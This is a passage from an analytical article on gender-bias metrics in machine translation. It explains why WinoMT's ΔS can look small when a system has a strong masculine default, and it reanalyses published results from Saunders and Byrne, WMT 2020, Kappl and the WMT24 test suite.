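A strong masculine default cancels out of ΔS, and it also limits how much stereotypes can change ΔS. Suppose that 90% of the 200 translations in the example are masculine, so only 20 are feminine. ΔS is largest if all 20 are about nurses. The masculine rate is then 100% for mechanics and 80% for nurses, so ΔS is 20. If all 20 are about mechanics, ΔS is −20, its lowest possible value.

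In general, the masculine rates for the two types of occupation add up to 2*m*, and neither can be below 0 or above 1. The difference between them therefore can't exceed 2*m* or 2(1 − *m*), whichever is smaller:

|ΔS| ≤ 2 × min(*m*, 1 − *m*)

The recall difference is 2*m* − 1, so this is the same as saying that the sizes of ΔS and the recall difference can't add up to more than 100 points. With a masculine rate of 95%, ΔS can be at most 10 points, however strongly the occupation affects the few feminine translations.

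High accuracy limits ΔS as well. The pro- and anti-stereotypical accuracies average out to the accuracy on the two sets together, and neither can exceed 100%. At an average of 90%, the most unequal combination is 100% and 80%. The general rule is:

|ΔS| ≤ 2 × (1 − accuracy)

This second limit involves only the two accuracies, so it needs no assumption about unknown outputs. Calculating it requires the accuracy on the two matched sets rather than the overall WinoMT figure, which also includes the "they" sentences.

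An accuracy of 90% and a masculine rate of 90% thus both keep ΔS to 20 or less. The accurate system gets 90% of people right, while the system with the high masculine rate can get at most 60% right, since it produces only 20 feminine nouns for 100 women. Either system could have a ΔS of 10, so a user couldn't tell from that score which of the two they were using.

Dividing a reported ΔS by the maximum possible at that accuracy, 2 × (1 − accuracy), gives the anti-stereotypical set's share of the errors minus the pro-stereotypical set's share. The result is 100% if all the errors are in the anti-stereotypical set, even when there are only a few.

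In Kappl's results for translation from German into Spanish, SYSTRAN and Amazon Translate had nearly the same ΔS, 6.6 and 6.8, but very different numbers of errors. With 121 sentences in each set, both figures correspond to about eight more errors on the anti-stereotypical sentences than on the pro-stereotypical ones. But SYSTRAN made only 17 errors in the whole test of 288 sentences, while Amazon made nearly 80. SYSTRAN's errors leaned heavily towards the stereotype. Most of Amazon's had no net effect on ΔS, either because they occurred equally in both sets or because they were in sentences that belong to neither set, such as those about patients and visitors.

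## How a masculine default produces a small gap

Saunders and Byrne came across the problem in a system of their own. They were looking for ways to reduce gender bias, and as a starting point they trained three ordinary translation systems, from English into German, Spanish and Hebrew. On WinoMT, the Spanish system had a ΔS of only 2.0. The four commercial systems that Stanovsky and colleagues had tested a year earlier had gaps of 15.0 to 23.2 in Spanish:

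| English–Spanish system | Gender accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 59.4 | 15.4 | 22.3 |
| Google | 53.1 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Saunders and Byrne's baseline | 49.6 | 36.7 | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 47.3 | 36.8 | 23.2 |
| SYSTRAN | 45.6 | 46.3 | 15.0 |

Measured by ΔS, the new system was far less biased than any of the commercial ones, but it got only about half of the sentences right, and its ΔG was larger than Google's or Amazon's.

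Saunders and Byrne found the reason by counting the genders in the output. The system produced 6.3 masculine translations for every feminine one, so it was close to the always-masculine translator, whose ΔS is zero. They warned against drawing conclusions from ΔS without first checking ΔG and the ratio of masculine to feminine outputs.

Their figures also allow an estimate of how the system treated men and women. A ratio of 6.3 to 1 means that 86.3% of the translations were masculine, which puts the recall difference at about 73 points. If every "they" sentence counted as an error, the accuracy on the remaining sentences was 52.9%. Two recalls that average 52.9% and differ by 73 points are about 89% for men and 17% for women. (Those recalls would give a ΔG of about 37, close to the published 36.7, so the estimate can't be far off.)

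The Spanish system had the strongest masculine default even though its training text, 10 million sentence pairs from United Nations documents, was the most balanced by gender. Saunders and Byrne counted the English sentences containing male words such as "he" and "man" and those containing female words. The male sentences outnumbered the female ones by 2.4 to 1 in the German system's training text, 1.8 to 1 in the Hebrew system's and 1.1 to 1 in the Spanish system's. Much of the balance in the United Nations text came from phrases like "empower women" and "violence against women", which mention women without naming anyone's occupation.

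### Where the feminine translations went

The high share of masculine translations only partly explains the small gap. With 86% of translations masculine, ΔS could still be as high as about 27 points. A gap of 2 points also requires nearly equal masculine rates for mechanics and nurses, about 87% and 85%. The system therefore also distributed its few feminine nouns with little regard to the stereotype, and only about 54% of them went to female-stereotyped occupations.

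Other systems had a strong masculine default without a small ΔS. Microsoft's Spanish translations had almost the same ΔG as the baseline (36.8 against 36.7), but their ΔS was more than eleven times as large. SYSTRAN's Spanish translations had an even larger ΔG and a ΔS of 15.0.

A more detailed comparison comes from Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023), in *A Tale of Pronouns*, who tested language models that developers had trained to follow instructions. They published separate accuracies for men and women in each type of occupation. For a model called mT0, translating into Spanish, these give the following masculine rates, if every error counts as a noun of the wrong gender:

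| Masculine rate (%) | "he" | "she" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male-stereotyped occupations | 94.3 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Female-stereotyped occupations | 86.0 | 63.4 | 74.7 |

Overall, 83% of mT0's translations were masculine, almost as many as in the baseline. But three-quarters of its feminine nouns went to female-stereotyped occupations, and the difference between the two averages is 16.7 points. (The paper itself gives a ΔS of 42.7 for this model, which can't be the difference between the accuracies it reports.)

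It is unclear why the baseline's feminine nouns were so evenly spread. United Nations documents probably mention few hairdressers and housekeepers, so the system may have had little chance to learn which jobs Spanish text presents as women's. Errors by the scoring program may also have contributed. The program disagreed with human readers on about one label in eight in the 2019 study, and 14% of the baseline's labels were feminine, so some of those may have been masculine nouns that it misread. There is no obvious reason for such errors to follow a stereotype.

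### Other small gaps, with and without the default

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning* (Fleisig and Fellbaum, 2022) reports a small gap in German too. Before debiasing, T5, a general-purpose language model, had a ΔS of 1.5, a ΔG of 27.5 and an accuracy of 53.7% in German. An estimate like the one for Spanish suggests that roughly four in five of its translations were masculine.

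The remedy uses a second model, the adversary, to predict gender information from the translation model's internal representation of the sentence. Training penalises the translation model for making this prediction easier. The adversary predicts how far the representation leans towards "she" or "he" in one version of the method, and which pronouns occurred in the other.

| English–German system | Gender accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔS |
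|---|---|---|---|
| T5, before the remedy | 53.7 | 27.5 | 1.5 |
| T5, "she"–"he" direction | 72.7 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| T5, pronouns | 78.9 | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| Flan-T5 | 66.9 | 2.7 | −0.2 |

The "she"–"he" version raised accuracy by 19 points and removed nearly all of ΔG, but it made the system worse as measured by ΔS. The pronoun version raised accuracy by 25 points but barely changed ΔS, so a reader who saw only the two ΔS values, 1.5 and 0.8, would think the remedy had almost no effect.

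The last row comes from Attanasio and colleagues. Flan-T5, the other model in their study, had the smallest gap of all, but without a strong masculine default. Its accuracy for men was 80% in male-stereotyped occupations and 77% in female-stereotyped ones. For women it was 68% and 65%. About 56% of its translations were therefore masculine, a mild preference, and the occupation's stereotype made almost no difference to accuracy for either gender. This near-zero gap is much closer to what the test's designers had in mind. But Flan-T5 had a large ΔS in Spanish, so it hadn't stopped using stereotypes altogether.

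### What happened when the default weakened

Saunders and Byrne then fine-tuned their baseline, meaning they continued its training on a small amount of new text. They wrote 388 English sentences on the pattern "The engineer finished his work" and "The engineer finished her work", using 194 occupations, and added Spanish translations. A system could score better on WinoMT after this just because it had learned the Spanish words for the occupations in the test. To rule that out, they made a second version without those occupations, keeping 216 of the sentences and replacing the rest with others such as "The tall woman finished her work".

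| Spanish system | Gender accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔS | Masculine outputs per feminine output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49.6 | 36.7 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Set without test occupations | 64.1 | 9.5 | −10.3 | 2.4 |
| Full set | 68.6 | 5.2 | −8.7 | 1.9 |
| Full set, longer training | 72.4 | 0.8 | −3.9 | 1.5 |

A few hundred short sentences that included none of the test's occupations raised accuracy by 14.5 points and removed most of the excess masculine nouns. General translation quality fell slightly. Every gender measure improved except ΔS, which moved further from zero. Saunders and Byrne count a ΔS closer to zero as better, and by that standard the baseline has the best ΔS in the table. They nevertheless write that the full set improved all the WinoMT measures in all three languages, which isn't true of ΔS in Spanish.

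A ΔS of −10.3 means that the system used the masculine more often for nurses (about 76%) than for mechanics (about 65%). A masculine default can't produce this result, since it pulls ΔS towards zero from either side. The paper doesn't explain the negative values.

Whether fine-tuning on the set improves or worsens ΔS seems to depend on the system's starting value rather than on the sentences themselves. Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, fine-tuned a different English–Spanish system on the full set. Its accuracy rose from 55.8% to 76.8%, and its ΔS fell by 5.9 points, from 17.9 to 12.0, which counts as an improvement. ΔS also fell in Saunders and Byrne's baseline, by 10.7 points, but this counts as a deterioration because that system started from a different value.

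Naik and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning, which raised accuracy, teaches a system to copy the gender of any pronoun in the sentence, regardless of whom it refers to. In a sentence where a hairdresser shouts at a driver because "she" crashed the car, their French baseline made both people masculine, while the fine-tuned systems made both feminine. WinoMT counts the feminine version as correct because it checks only the driver's gender.

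Saunders and Byrne also applied their fine-tuned models to the commercial systems' output. They generated versions of each finished translation with other gender endings, then used the model with the longest training to select among them. Microsoft's Spanish accuracy rose from 47.3% to 65.8%, while its ΔG fell from 36.8 to 3.8 and its ΔS from 23.2 to 1.9. The untreated baseline had almost the same ΔS, 2.0, on the same Spanish test, but gender was correct far more often in the corrected Microsoft translations.

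### Training a system on its own translations

In another experiment by Saunders and Byrne, the masculine default grew stronger. They selected the training sentences that contained a gendered English word, such as "he" or "woman". They fine-tuned one copy of each baseline on these sentences with the original translations, and another copy on the same sentences with the baseline's own translations.

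| Target language | Original translations: masculine per feminine | ΔS | Own translations: masculine per feminine | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.1 | 15.6 | 3.9 | 13.9 |
| Spanish | 4.0 | 10.8 | 5.4 | −4.8 |
| Hebrew | 2.0 | 31.7 | 3.0 | 20.9 |

In all three languages, the copy trained on the baseline's translations produced more masculine nouns and had a lower ΔS. Saunders and Byrne suspected that the baseline had amplified its bias while translating the training sentences, and wrote that predicting too many masculine nouns "lowers ΔS artificially".

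Always choosing the most probable translation can explain this kind of amplification. If a system gives the masculine noun for an occupation a 60% probability, it will use that noun every time, and a system trained on its output will see no feminine forms for that occupation. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of training translation systems on the output of other systems, supports this explanation. Training on several translations of each sentence led to less gender bias on WinoMT than training on one, and the bias fell further when the extra translations were sampled at random instead of being the most probable ones.

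The evidence that the default lowered ΔS is stronger for German and Hebrew than for Spanish. A higher ratio lowers the limit on ΔS. If ΔS had shrunk in proportion to that limit, it would have fallen from 15.6 to about 13 in German, from 31.7 to about 24 in Hebrew, and from 10.8 to about 8 in Spanish. The observed values were fairly close to this in German (13.9) and Hebrew (20.9), but ΔS in Spanish fell to −4.8. The extra masculine nouns could therefore account for most of the change in German and Hebrew, but in Spanish something else must have changed which occupations received feminine nouns.

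### A threshold model

A small model shows how a default can hide a stereotype that is still present. Suppose that a system adds up three influences and writes a masculine noun if the total is above zero:

masculine if *b* + *s* × occupation + *c* × pronoun > 0

Here "occupation" is +1 for a mechanic and −1 for a nurse, and "pronoun" is +1 for "he" and −1 for "she". The number *b* is the strength of the masculine default, *s* is the strength of the occupation's association with a gender, and *c* is the weight of the pronoun.

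There is evidence that real systems respond to stereotypes, a masculine default and the pronoun. Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2024), in *WMT24 Test Suite*, tested translation systems on dialogues about characters with stereotypically male or female descriptions. When nothing settled a character's gender, male-stereotyped characters were very likely to get masculine adjectives. Feminine adjectives were more common for female-stereotyped characters, but the baseline favored the masculine. Attanasio and colleagues estimated how much each English word contributed to the choice of the translated noun, and found that the pronoun contributed less when the noun's gender was wrong.

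In the following table *s* is always 1, and each of the middle four columns gives the total for one kind of sentence:

| *b*, *c* | Mechanic, "he" | Mechanic, "she" | Nurse, "he" | Nurse, "she" | Pro / anti accuracy (%) | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 50 / 50 | 0 |
| 0.5, 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 100 / 50 | 50 |
| 0.5, 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 | −3.5 | 100 / 100 | 0 |

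With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the default is so strong that even a female nurse scores above zero, so everyone is translated as masculine. With *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, the female nurse becomes feminine because her occupation and her pronoun both lower her score. The female mechanic stays masculine because the default and her occupation together outweigh her pronoun. With *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 3, the pronoun always determines the gender. ΔS goes from 0 to 50 and back to 0 across these three cases, although the association between occupation and gender is equally strong in all of them.

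If none of the three numbers is negative, ΔS depends on whether one influence is stronger than the other two combined. If that influence is the default or the pronoun, ΔS is zero. If it is the occupation, ΔS is 100. If no influence is that strong, each noun takes the gender favored by at least two of the three, and ΔS is 50.

This last case can be recognised because the system follows the pronoun for nurses but never for mechanics. In March 2026, Manna and colleagues found a weaker form of this pattern in translations into Italian. Of the sentence pairs that Llama 2 got right for both pronouns, 73.4% were about female-stereotyped occupations. The share was 77.4% for TowerBase, a version of Llama 2 with further training on translation data, and 82.3% for the older translation system OPUS-MT.

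A strong masculine default need not cause mistakes if the pronoun has a stronger effect. With *b* = 1.5, *s* = 1 and *c* = 3, the model translates all four kinds of sentence correctly. If the pronoun is "they" and counts as zero, the model makes both the mechanic and the nurse masculine. TowerPlus behaves much like this. When Manna and colleagues replaced the gendered pronouns with neutral ones in their November 2026 study, TowerPlus used the masculine for 89.1% to 92.8% of people, depending on the target language. That was the strongest masculine preference of any model they tested, and TowerPlus was also the best at getting both sentences of a pair right.

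The model assumes that every occupation in a group has an equally strong stereotypical association. A real system may have a strong association for nurses and hardly any for editors, so its occupations would be spread over several rows of the table and its ΔS would fall between the values in those rows.

### A correct measurement or a missed stereotype?

When *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the system associates nurses with women just as strongly as in the other two cases, but ΔS is zero. One can see the zero as a failure of the measure or as a correct result that people misread.

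A ΔS of zero accurately describes this output, because ΔS compares the nouns that a system writes for different occupations, and here the occupation didn't change the gender of any noun. A female nurse became *el enfermero*, the opposite of what the stereotype predicts. The mistake is to take the zero as a sign of fairness. Stanovsky and colleagues made that mistake easier when they wrote that higher values indicate stronger biases, since readers may infer that a low value means little bias. Papi and colleagues chose a safer wording for the gaps in their own comparison. They wrote that a value near zero means "comparable performance across conditions", which is true even when both accuracies are 50%.

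On this view, insofar as the default lowered ΔS when the systems learned from their own translations, their output did depend less on the occupation. The reason was that they mistranslated more women, but "artificially" is still the wrong word for the drop in ΔS.

*When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) makes a general case for judging systems by their output, using decision models rather than translation models. Decision models are language models that choose among fixed options, such as granting or refusing a loan, and software then acts on the most probable option. Five of the six models gave women a significantly higher probability of a favorable answer than men, but replacing a man with a woman changed only 1% to 3.5% of the top answers. Havinga concludes that an audit should read a model the same way the application does. Most translation software shows the user one translation,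 so an association that never changes that translation does not harm the user.

The association may not stay hidden, however, if the system picks words differently. Suppose the total in the threshold model is the natural logarithm of the odds of a masculine noun, and the system draws each noun at random with those odds instead of always taking the likelier one. With no other change to the system, ΔS for the three rows of the table would be about 13, 37 and 11. In the first row, where ΔS was zero, the system would now use a feminine noun for a female nurse 27% of the time and for a male mechanic less than 1% of the time.

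Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, drew 128 translations of each sentence from real systems. In one example, a mechanic calls to say that "she" had completed the repair. When translating into Spanish, OPUS-MT made the mechanic feminine in 43 of the 128 translations, but in none when the pronoun was "he" or "they". A test that scores one translation per sentence would probably have recorded a masculine noun for all three pronouns and missed the effect of the pronoun. It would probably also have missed the effect of a debiasing method that raised the number from 43 to 55, which is still a minority.

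That example concerns the pronoun, and it can't distinguish a stereotype from a masculine default, because both predict a masculine translation of "mechanic" when the pronoun is "they". Staliūnaitė and colleagues examined a range of cues, including occupational stereotypes, and found that most of them significantly affected how varied the translations were across the whole test set. Translations varied less with masculine cues and more with feminine ones, as one would expect if feminine cues have to counteract a default.

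A score can also measure the association before the system chooses a word. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (2023) describes one for language models that fill in a missing word in an English sentence. The score divides the probability of "he" by the probability of "she" in each WinoBias sentence, averages these ratios separately for male- and female-stereotyped occupations, and divides the first average by the second. A general preference for "he" multiplies both averages by the same factor, so it cancels out. If the totals in the threshold model are logarithms of such ratios, the corresponding score is *e*^(2*s*), or about 7.4, in all three rows of the table. ΔS also compares the two types of occupation, but only after the system has converted each total into a single gender, when a strong default may already have removed the difference.

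Both arguments are sound, but for different purposes. ΔS correctly shows whether stereotypes affect the translations a system now produces. It is a poor guide for a developer who plans to weaken the default, sample the output or offer users alternative translations, because any of these could reveal a hidden association.

The small gap in Saunders and Byrne's Spanish baseline seems to have hidden little stereotyping. Most of the system's feminine nouns did not go to female-stereotyped occupations, as mT0's did and as they should have if the system had strongly associated the test's occupations with women or men. Fine-tuning then removed much of the masculine default, which should have exposed a hidden stereotype as a positive ΔS, but ΔS became negative. The evidence for T5 in German is mixed, since ΔS rose to 7.3 under one version of the remedy and fell to 0.8 under the other. None of this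 is conclusive, because further training can change the association along with the default. A direct test would compare the probabilities that the baseline gives to *la enfermera* and *el enfermero*, and to *la mecánica* and *el mecánico*, in the same sentences.

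## Why the gap can widen before it closes as systems improve

Making a translation system more accurate can increase its ΔS. In the threshold model, weakening the masculine default raised ΔS from 0 to 50, and ΔS returned to 0 only when the pronoun became the strongest influence. Real systems show a similar rise and fall, most clearly in a 2020 evaluation of systems that varied widely in quality.

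### The WMT 2020 evaluation

WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, holds a yearly contest in which universities and companies translate the same texts. Kocmi and colleagues ran WinoMT on 19 entries to the 2020 news translation task and on four commercial services, which they anonymised. Most of the 23 systems covered only some of the four target languages (Czech, German, Polish and Russian), so there are 47 results. ΔS was positive in all of them. Four results show how little its size says about quality:

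| System and target language | Gender accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| zlabs-nlp, Polish | 46.1 | 50.3 | 4.3 |
| WMTBiomedBaseline, German | 49.5 | 34.5 | 5.9 |
| zlabs-nlp, German | 71.9 | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| CUNI-DocTransformer, Czech | 83.6 | 2.2 | 22.7 |

The Polish result of zlabs-nlp has the smallest ΔS of the 47, so it would rank first on that measure alone, but it also has the largest ΔG. CUNI-DocTransformer has the highest accuracy, and its ΔS is more than five times that of zlabs-nlp. Judging by accuracy and ΔG, zlabs-nlp gave the right gender to roughly 85% of the men and 7% of the women in Polish, while CUNI-DocTransformer was right for about 90% of the men and 77% of the women in Czech.

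The difference between Polish and Czech can't explain this. The other 13 systems that translated into Polish had ΔS values between 21.3 and 35.1, and all had a smaller ΔG than zlabs-nlp. In German, zlabs-nlp had a fairly small ΔS without a strong masculine default, so the same system got a low ΔS for two different reasons.

However, Polish vocabulary adds somewhat to ΔS. Kocmi and colleagues list 16 occupations in the test, including mechanic and veterinarian, that have no feminine form in a dictionary of Polish grammar. A translator can still put *pani* ("Mrs") before the masculine noun, and the scoring program accepts this. But the systems made these occupations feminine for only 1.5% of the women. Three of the 16 (driver, mechanic and sheriff) are male-stereotyped occupations in the matched sets. A system that followed the cue everywhere else but left those three masculine would have a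 ΔS of about 8.

The rise and fall is easiest to see in the 12 Czech results, here in order of accuracy:

| System, English–Czech | Gender accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| zlabs-nlp | 49.9 | 38.3 | 16.3 |
| online-b | 56.9 | 29.7 | 19.2 |
| online-g | 62.0 | 22.5 | 25.9 |
| online-a | 63.3 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| eTranslation | 70.9 | 11.0 | 34.5 |
| online-z | 72.2 | 8.2 | 30.9 |
| UEDIN-CUNI | 72.5 | 9.4 | 28.9 |
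| CUNI-T2T-2018 | 77.6 | 5.5 | 28.1 |
| CUNI-Transformer | 78.0 | 5.6 | 31.8 |
| OPPO | 78.7 | 4.7 | 30.0 |
| SRPOL | 81.2 | 3.4 | 24.3 |
| CUNI-DocTransformer | 83.6 | 2.2 | 22.7 |

ΔG falls almost steadily as accuracy rises. ΔS roughly doubles between the weakest system and eTranslation, then declines, and the best system's ΔS is close to online-a's. CUNI-DocTransformer was trained on whole documents instead of separate sentences, which Kocmi and colleagues think may have helped it identify whom a pronoun refers to.

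These are separate systems from different teams, so the table doesn't show one system improving over time.

### Do better systems stereotype more?

Kocmi and colleagues also compared the three scores with BLEU, as a measure of general translation quality. They report these correlations across all the results:

| | ΔG | ΔS | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender accuracy | −0.85 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| ΔG | | −0.38 | −0.72 |
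| ΔS | | | 0.21 |

Systems with higher BLEU scores tended to have a smaller ΔG and a slightly larger ΔS. Kocmi and colleagues inferred from this, and from the correlation between accuracy and ΔS, that stronger systems may overfit to stereotypical examples. They concluded that as quality improves, models make fewer errors "but rely more often on the stereotypical genders". They attributed this to the training data, which usually contain more people in stereotypical jobs than in non-stereotypical jobs.

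The correlations only weakly support that conclusion. A correlation of 0.21 means that BLEU accounts for about 4% of the variation in ΔS. The figures also pool four languages, although BLEU scores aren't comparable between languages. One of the four is Russian, where accuracy and ΔS were both low, partly because the program found no gender in about 13% of cases. A correlation also measures only a straight-line relationship, so it can't capture a rise followed by a fall. In the 13 German results, the correlation between accuracy and ΔS is about 0.23, but leaving out the weakest system changes it to −0.48.

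In one respect the conclusion is right. If the pro- and anti-stereotypical accuracies average out to the overall accuracy, which should be nearly true in Czech because the matched sets make up most of that test, three of the Czech systems look like this:

| System, English–Czech (estimates, %) | Pro-stereotypical accuracy | Anti-stereotypical accuracy | Outputs that are feminine | Feminine outputs in female-stereotyped occupations |
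|---|---|---|---|---|
| zlabs-nlp | 58 | 42 | 13 | 82 |
| eTranslation | 88 | 54 | 31 | 78 |
| CUNI-DocTransformer | 95 | 72 | 43 | 63 |

Better systems make fewer errors on anti-stereotypical sentences, such as those about female mechanics or male nurses, but these errors make up a larger share of their total. The share rises from 58% for zlabs-nlp to about 80% for eTranslation and 85% for CUNI-DocTransformer. CUNI-DocTransformer mistranslated about 28 in 100 anti-stereotypical sentences, compared with 58 in 100 for zlabs-nlp.

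The first two columns also show why ΔS widened before it narrowed. Most of the improvement from zlabs-nlp to eTranslation is in the pro-stereotypical set. That set then has little room left to improve, and most of the improvement from eTranslation to CUNI-DocTransformer is in the anti-stereotypical set.

The alternative to Kocmi and colleagues' reading is that the weaker systems already associated occupations with genders, but their masculine default hid this. The last two columns (estimated from accuracy, ΔG and ΔS, with an allowance for unknown outputs) favor this alternative. Only about one in eight of zlabs-nlp's nouns was feminine, but four in five of those were for female-stereotyped occupations. For eTranslation that share was nearly the same, but it produced many more feminine nouns, which was enough to double ΔS.

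The estimates are rough and don't rule out that systems learn some stereotypes. A weak system may be unable to produce the feminine form of many occupations. It would probably first learn the forms that are common in its training text, such as the Czech for a female nurse, so it would appear to stereotype more as its quality improved.

A developer could settle the question by saving copies of a single system at several stages of training and recording the probabilities each copy gives the masculine and feminine nouns for each occupation, in sentences identical except for "he", "she" or "they". If training only weakens the masculine default, the odds of a masculine noun should fall by about the same factor for mechanics and nurses. If the system is also learning stereotypes, the odds should fall faster for nurses. The WMT results can't distinguish these two cases because they contain only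 finished translations from systems with different training data.

### The same pattern in later systems

Google Translate comes closest to being a single system with results from different years. Stanovsky and colleagues tested it in 2019, and Sant, Escolano and colleagues repeated the test in *The power of Prompts* (2024). The 2024 study also covers two generations of Meta's multilingual translation models, M2M-100 (2020) and NLLB-200 (2022), and the chat version of the language model Llama 2.

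| System, English–Spanish | Gender accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, 2019 study | 53.1 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Google Translate, 2024 study | 70.9 | 2.2 | 24.3 |
| M2M-100 | 57.9 | 18.2 | 26.5 |
| NLLB-200 | 67.2 | 5.1 | 33.9 |
| Llama 2 chat, ordinary prompt | 53.3 | 23.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 2 chat, revised prompt | 65.0 | 9.7 | 22.1 |

In five years, Google Translate's accuracy rose by almost 18 points and its ΔG nearly disappeared, but its ΔS got slightly worse. Meta's newer model, NLLB-200, was also more accurate than the older M2M-100, with a much smaller ΔG but a larger ΔS. The same happened in Catalan, where ΔS rose from 24.6 for M2M-100 to 28.1 for NLLB-200. Judged by ΔS alone, neither Google's nor Meta's systems would appear to have improved.

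The last two rows show that ΔS doesn't have to widen. Sant and colleagues tried several prompts on the same model, and the best one improved all three scores. It contained five example translations of invented sentences like those in WinoMT, many of them about women or people in non-stereotypical jobs, each with short reasoning steps. The same examples without the reasoning steps lowered accuracy to 49.8% and left ΔG almost unchanged, so the steps seem to have mattered more than who the sentences were about.

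The steps may have helped by leading the model to give the pronoun more weight. Sant and colleagues also found less bias on two test sets drawn from real text, which suggests the gain wasn't specific to WinoMT, even though the prompt's sentences imitated that test. General translation quality fell slightly.

### A small gap with high accuracy

Among real systems, the clearest case of a near-zero ΔS with high accuracy is GPT-4o-mini in Kappl's 2025 test of translation from German:

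| System, German–Spanish | Gender accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8 | 1.7 | −0.8 |
| SYSTRAN | 94.1 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| DeepL | 83.1 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Amazon Translate | 72.7 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Google Translate | 66.8 | 11.9 | 15.6 |
| Microsoft Translator | 62.0 | 16.8 | 11.1 |

In a test this small, a ΔS of −0.8 is a difference of one sentence. GPT-4o-mini made about a dozen errors in the test, and in most of them the program found no gender. When Kappl left out the unknown outputs, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 99.0%.

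At the other end of the table, Microsoft has a smaller ΔS than Google, even though it was less accurate and had a larger ΔG. The test has too few sentences for that difference to be strong evidence. For a system that gets two-thirds of the sentences right, chance alone gives ΔS a standard deviation of about 6 points.

Translating from German is different from WinoMT's task, and in principle easier. In one of Kappl's sentences, *die Managerin* fires a male cleaner because she is angry. The article *die*, the ending *-in* and the pronoun *sie* all show that the manager is a woman. In English, only "she" would show this, and the system would have to work out that "she" is the manager. With German, it can ignore the pronoun and copy the noun's gender. The two people in each sentence always have opposite genders, so a system can't succeed by giving both the same one.

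Some systems seem to have benefited from this much more than others. SYSTRAN, which combines grammatical rules with statistics, was right in 94.1% of the sentences from German, compared with 45.6% from English in the 2019 study, though six years of development also separate the two results. Google Translate turned *die Managerin* into the masculine *el gerente* and was right in 66.8% of the sentences from German, compared with 70.9% from English a year earlier. Leaving out unknown outputs raises its German figure to 78.0%. The GPT-4o-mini result therefore shows that a faithful translator can produce a near-zero ΔS, but not that the same model would do as well when a pronoun is the only cue.

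OpenAI's model did not do as well in every language. From German into Russian, its accuracy was 55.4% and its ΔS was −15.5, meaning it did considerably better on the anti-stereotypical sentences. Kappl suggests that OpenAI may have had little Russian data from users, since it doesn't offer its models in Russia, but doesn't test this. DeepL's ΔS into Russian was only −3.0, but its accuracy was 42.3%. Judged by ΔS alone, DeepL did better in Russian than in Spanish, even though it got nearly twice as many sentences right in Spanish.

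There is good evidence that Tower+ handles gender well when translating from English. In Manna and colleagues' November 2026 study, where it appears as TowerPlus, the model followed the pronoun in most English–Spanish pairs. It also did well on a spoken version of WinoMT, in which one program transcribed the English and a language model translated the transcript. Papi and colleagues found that the F1 score for women was 3–4% higher than for men with Tower+, and 25–27% lower with Google's open model Gemma 3. The choice of transcription program made little difference.

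### Stereotypes in dialogue

A system that translates one kind of sentence accurately may still make stereotyped errors in another. *WMT24 Test Suite* includes short scenes in which a character uses an adjective to describe themselves. In one, a chaste secretary speaks to a handsome analyst. Each scene ends with "she said" or "he said", which shows the speaker's gender. A Spanish translation must give the adjective the matching ending, and the test scores that ending rather than the occupation word.

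The descriptions are deliberately heavy-handed. Each character has a stereotyped occupation together with a stereotyped adjective, so the pull is probably stronger than in WinoMT, where the occupation stands alone. The following table also gives each system's accuracy in other dialogues, which have no stereotypes and specify the gender of one speaker:

| System, English–Spanish | Pro-stereotypical accuracy (%) | Anti-stereotypical accuracy (%) | Accuracy without stereotypes (%) |
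|---|---|---|---|
| ONLINE-W | 98.5 | 41.4 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4 | 99.0 | 52.8 | 99.2 |
| Aya23 | 100.0 | 65.5 | 93.7 |
| Claude-3.5 | 100.0 | 74.3 | 99.7 |
| Unbabel-Tower70B | 99.5 | 97.1 | 92.4 |
| ONLINE-B | 98.0 | 99.6 | 72.8 |

Aya23, an open multilingual language model, made no mistakes when the speaker fitted the stereotype. When the speaker didn't, it got about a third of the adjectives wrong, and GPT-4 got nearly half wrong. Both did well in the dialogues without stereotypes, so they could produce the Spanish endings and link a pronoun to a speaker. About half of the systems in the study lost accuracy in this way. Word order may have contributed, because the pronoun comes after both the description and the adjective. A language model that writes its translation from left to right may already have written *la secretaria* before it gets to the pronoun.

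A masculine default cannot explain a small gap here for any of the 16 Spanish systems, since the lowest pro-stereotypical accuracy was 91%. ONLINE-B, a commercial service, defaulted strongly to the masculine when nothing indicated the character's gender, using masculine adjectives for 96% of male-stereotyped characters and 92% of female-stereotyped ones. But when there was a pronoun, it followed it almost perfectly.

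Yet ONLINE-B was far from the best system overall. In the dialogues without stereotypes, some adjectives describe the listener ("you're") instead of the speaker, and others come before the text has introduced the person they describe. ONLINE-B got 72.8% of these right, while GPT-4 and Claude-3.5 got more than 99%. ONLINE-B's near-zero gap was genuine for the simpler scenes, but a user translating a novel might be better off with Claude-3.5.

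The results also vary by language. ONLINE-W scored 41.4% on anti-stereotypical speakers in Spanish but 98.9% in Czech, while Llama3-70B did better in Spanish (86.3%) than in Czech (64.0%). In Icelandic, Aya23 was 13 points more accurate on anti-stereotypical speakers than on pro-stereotypical ones, although its accuracy was poor on both.

### Current models

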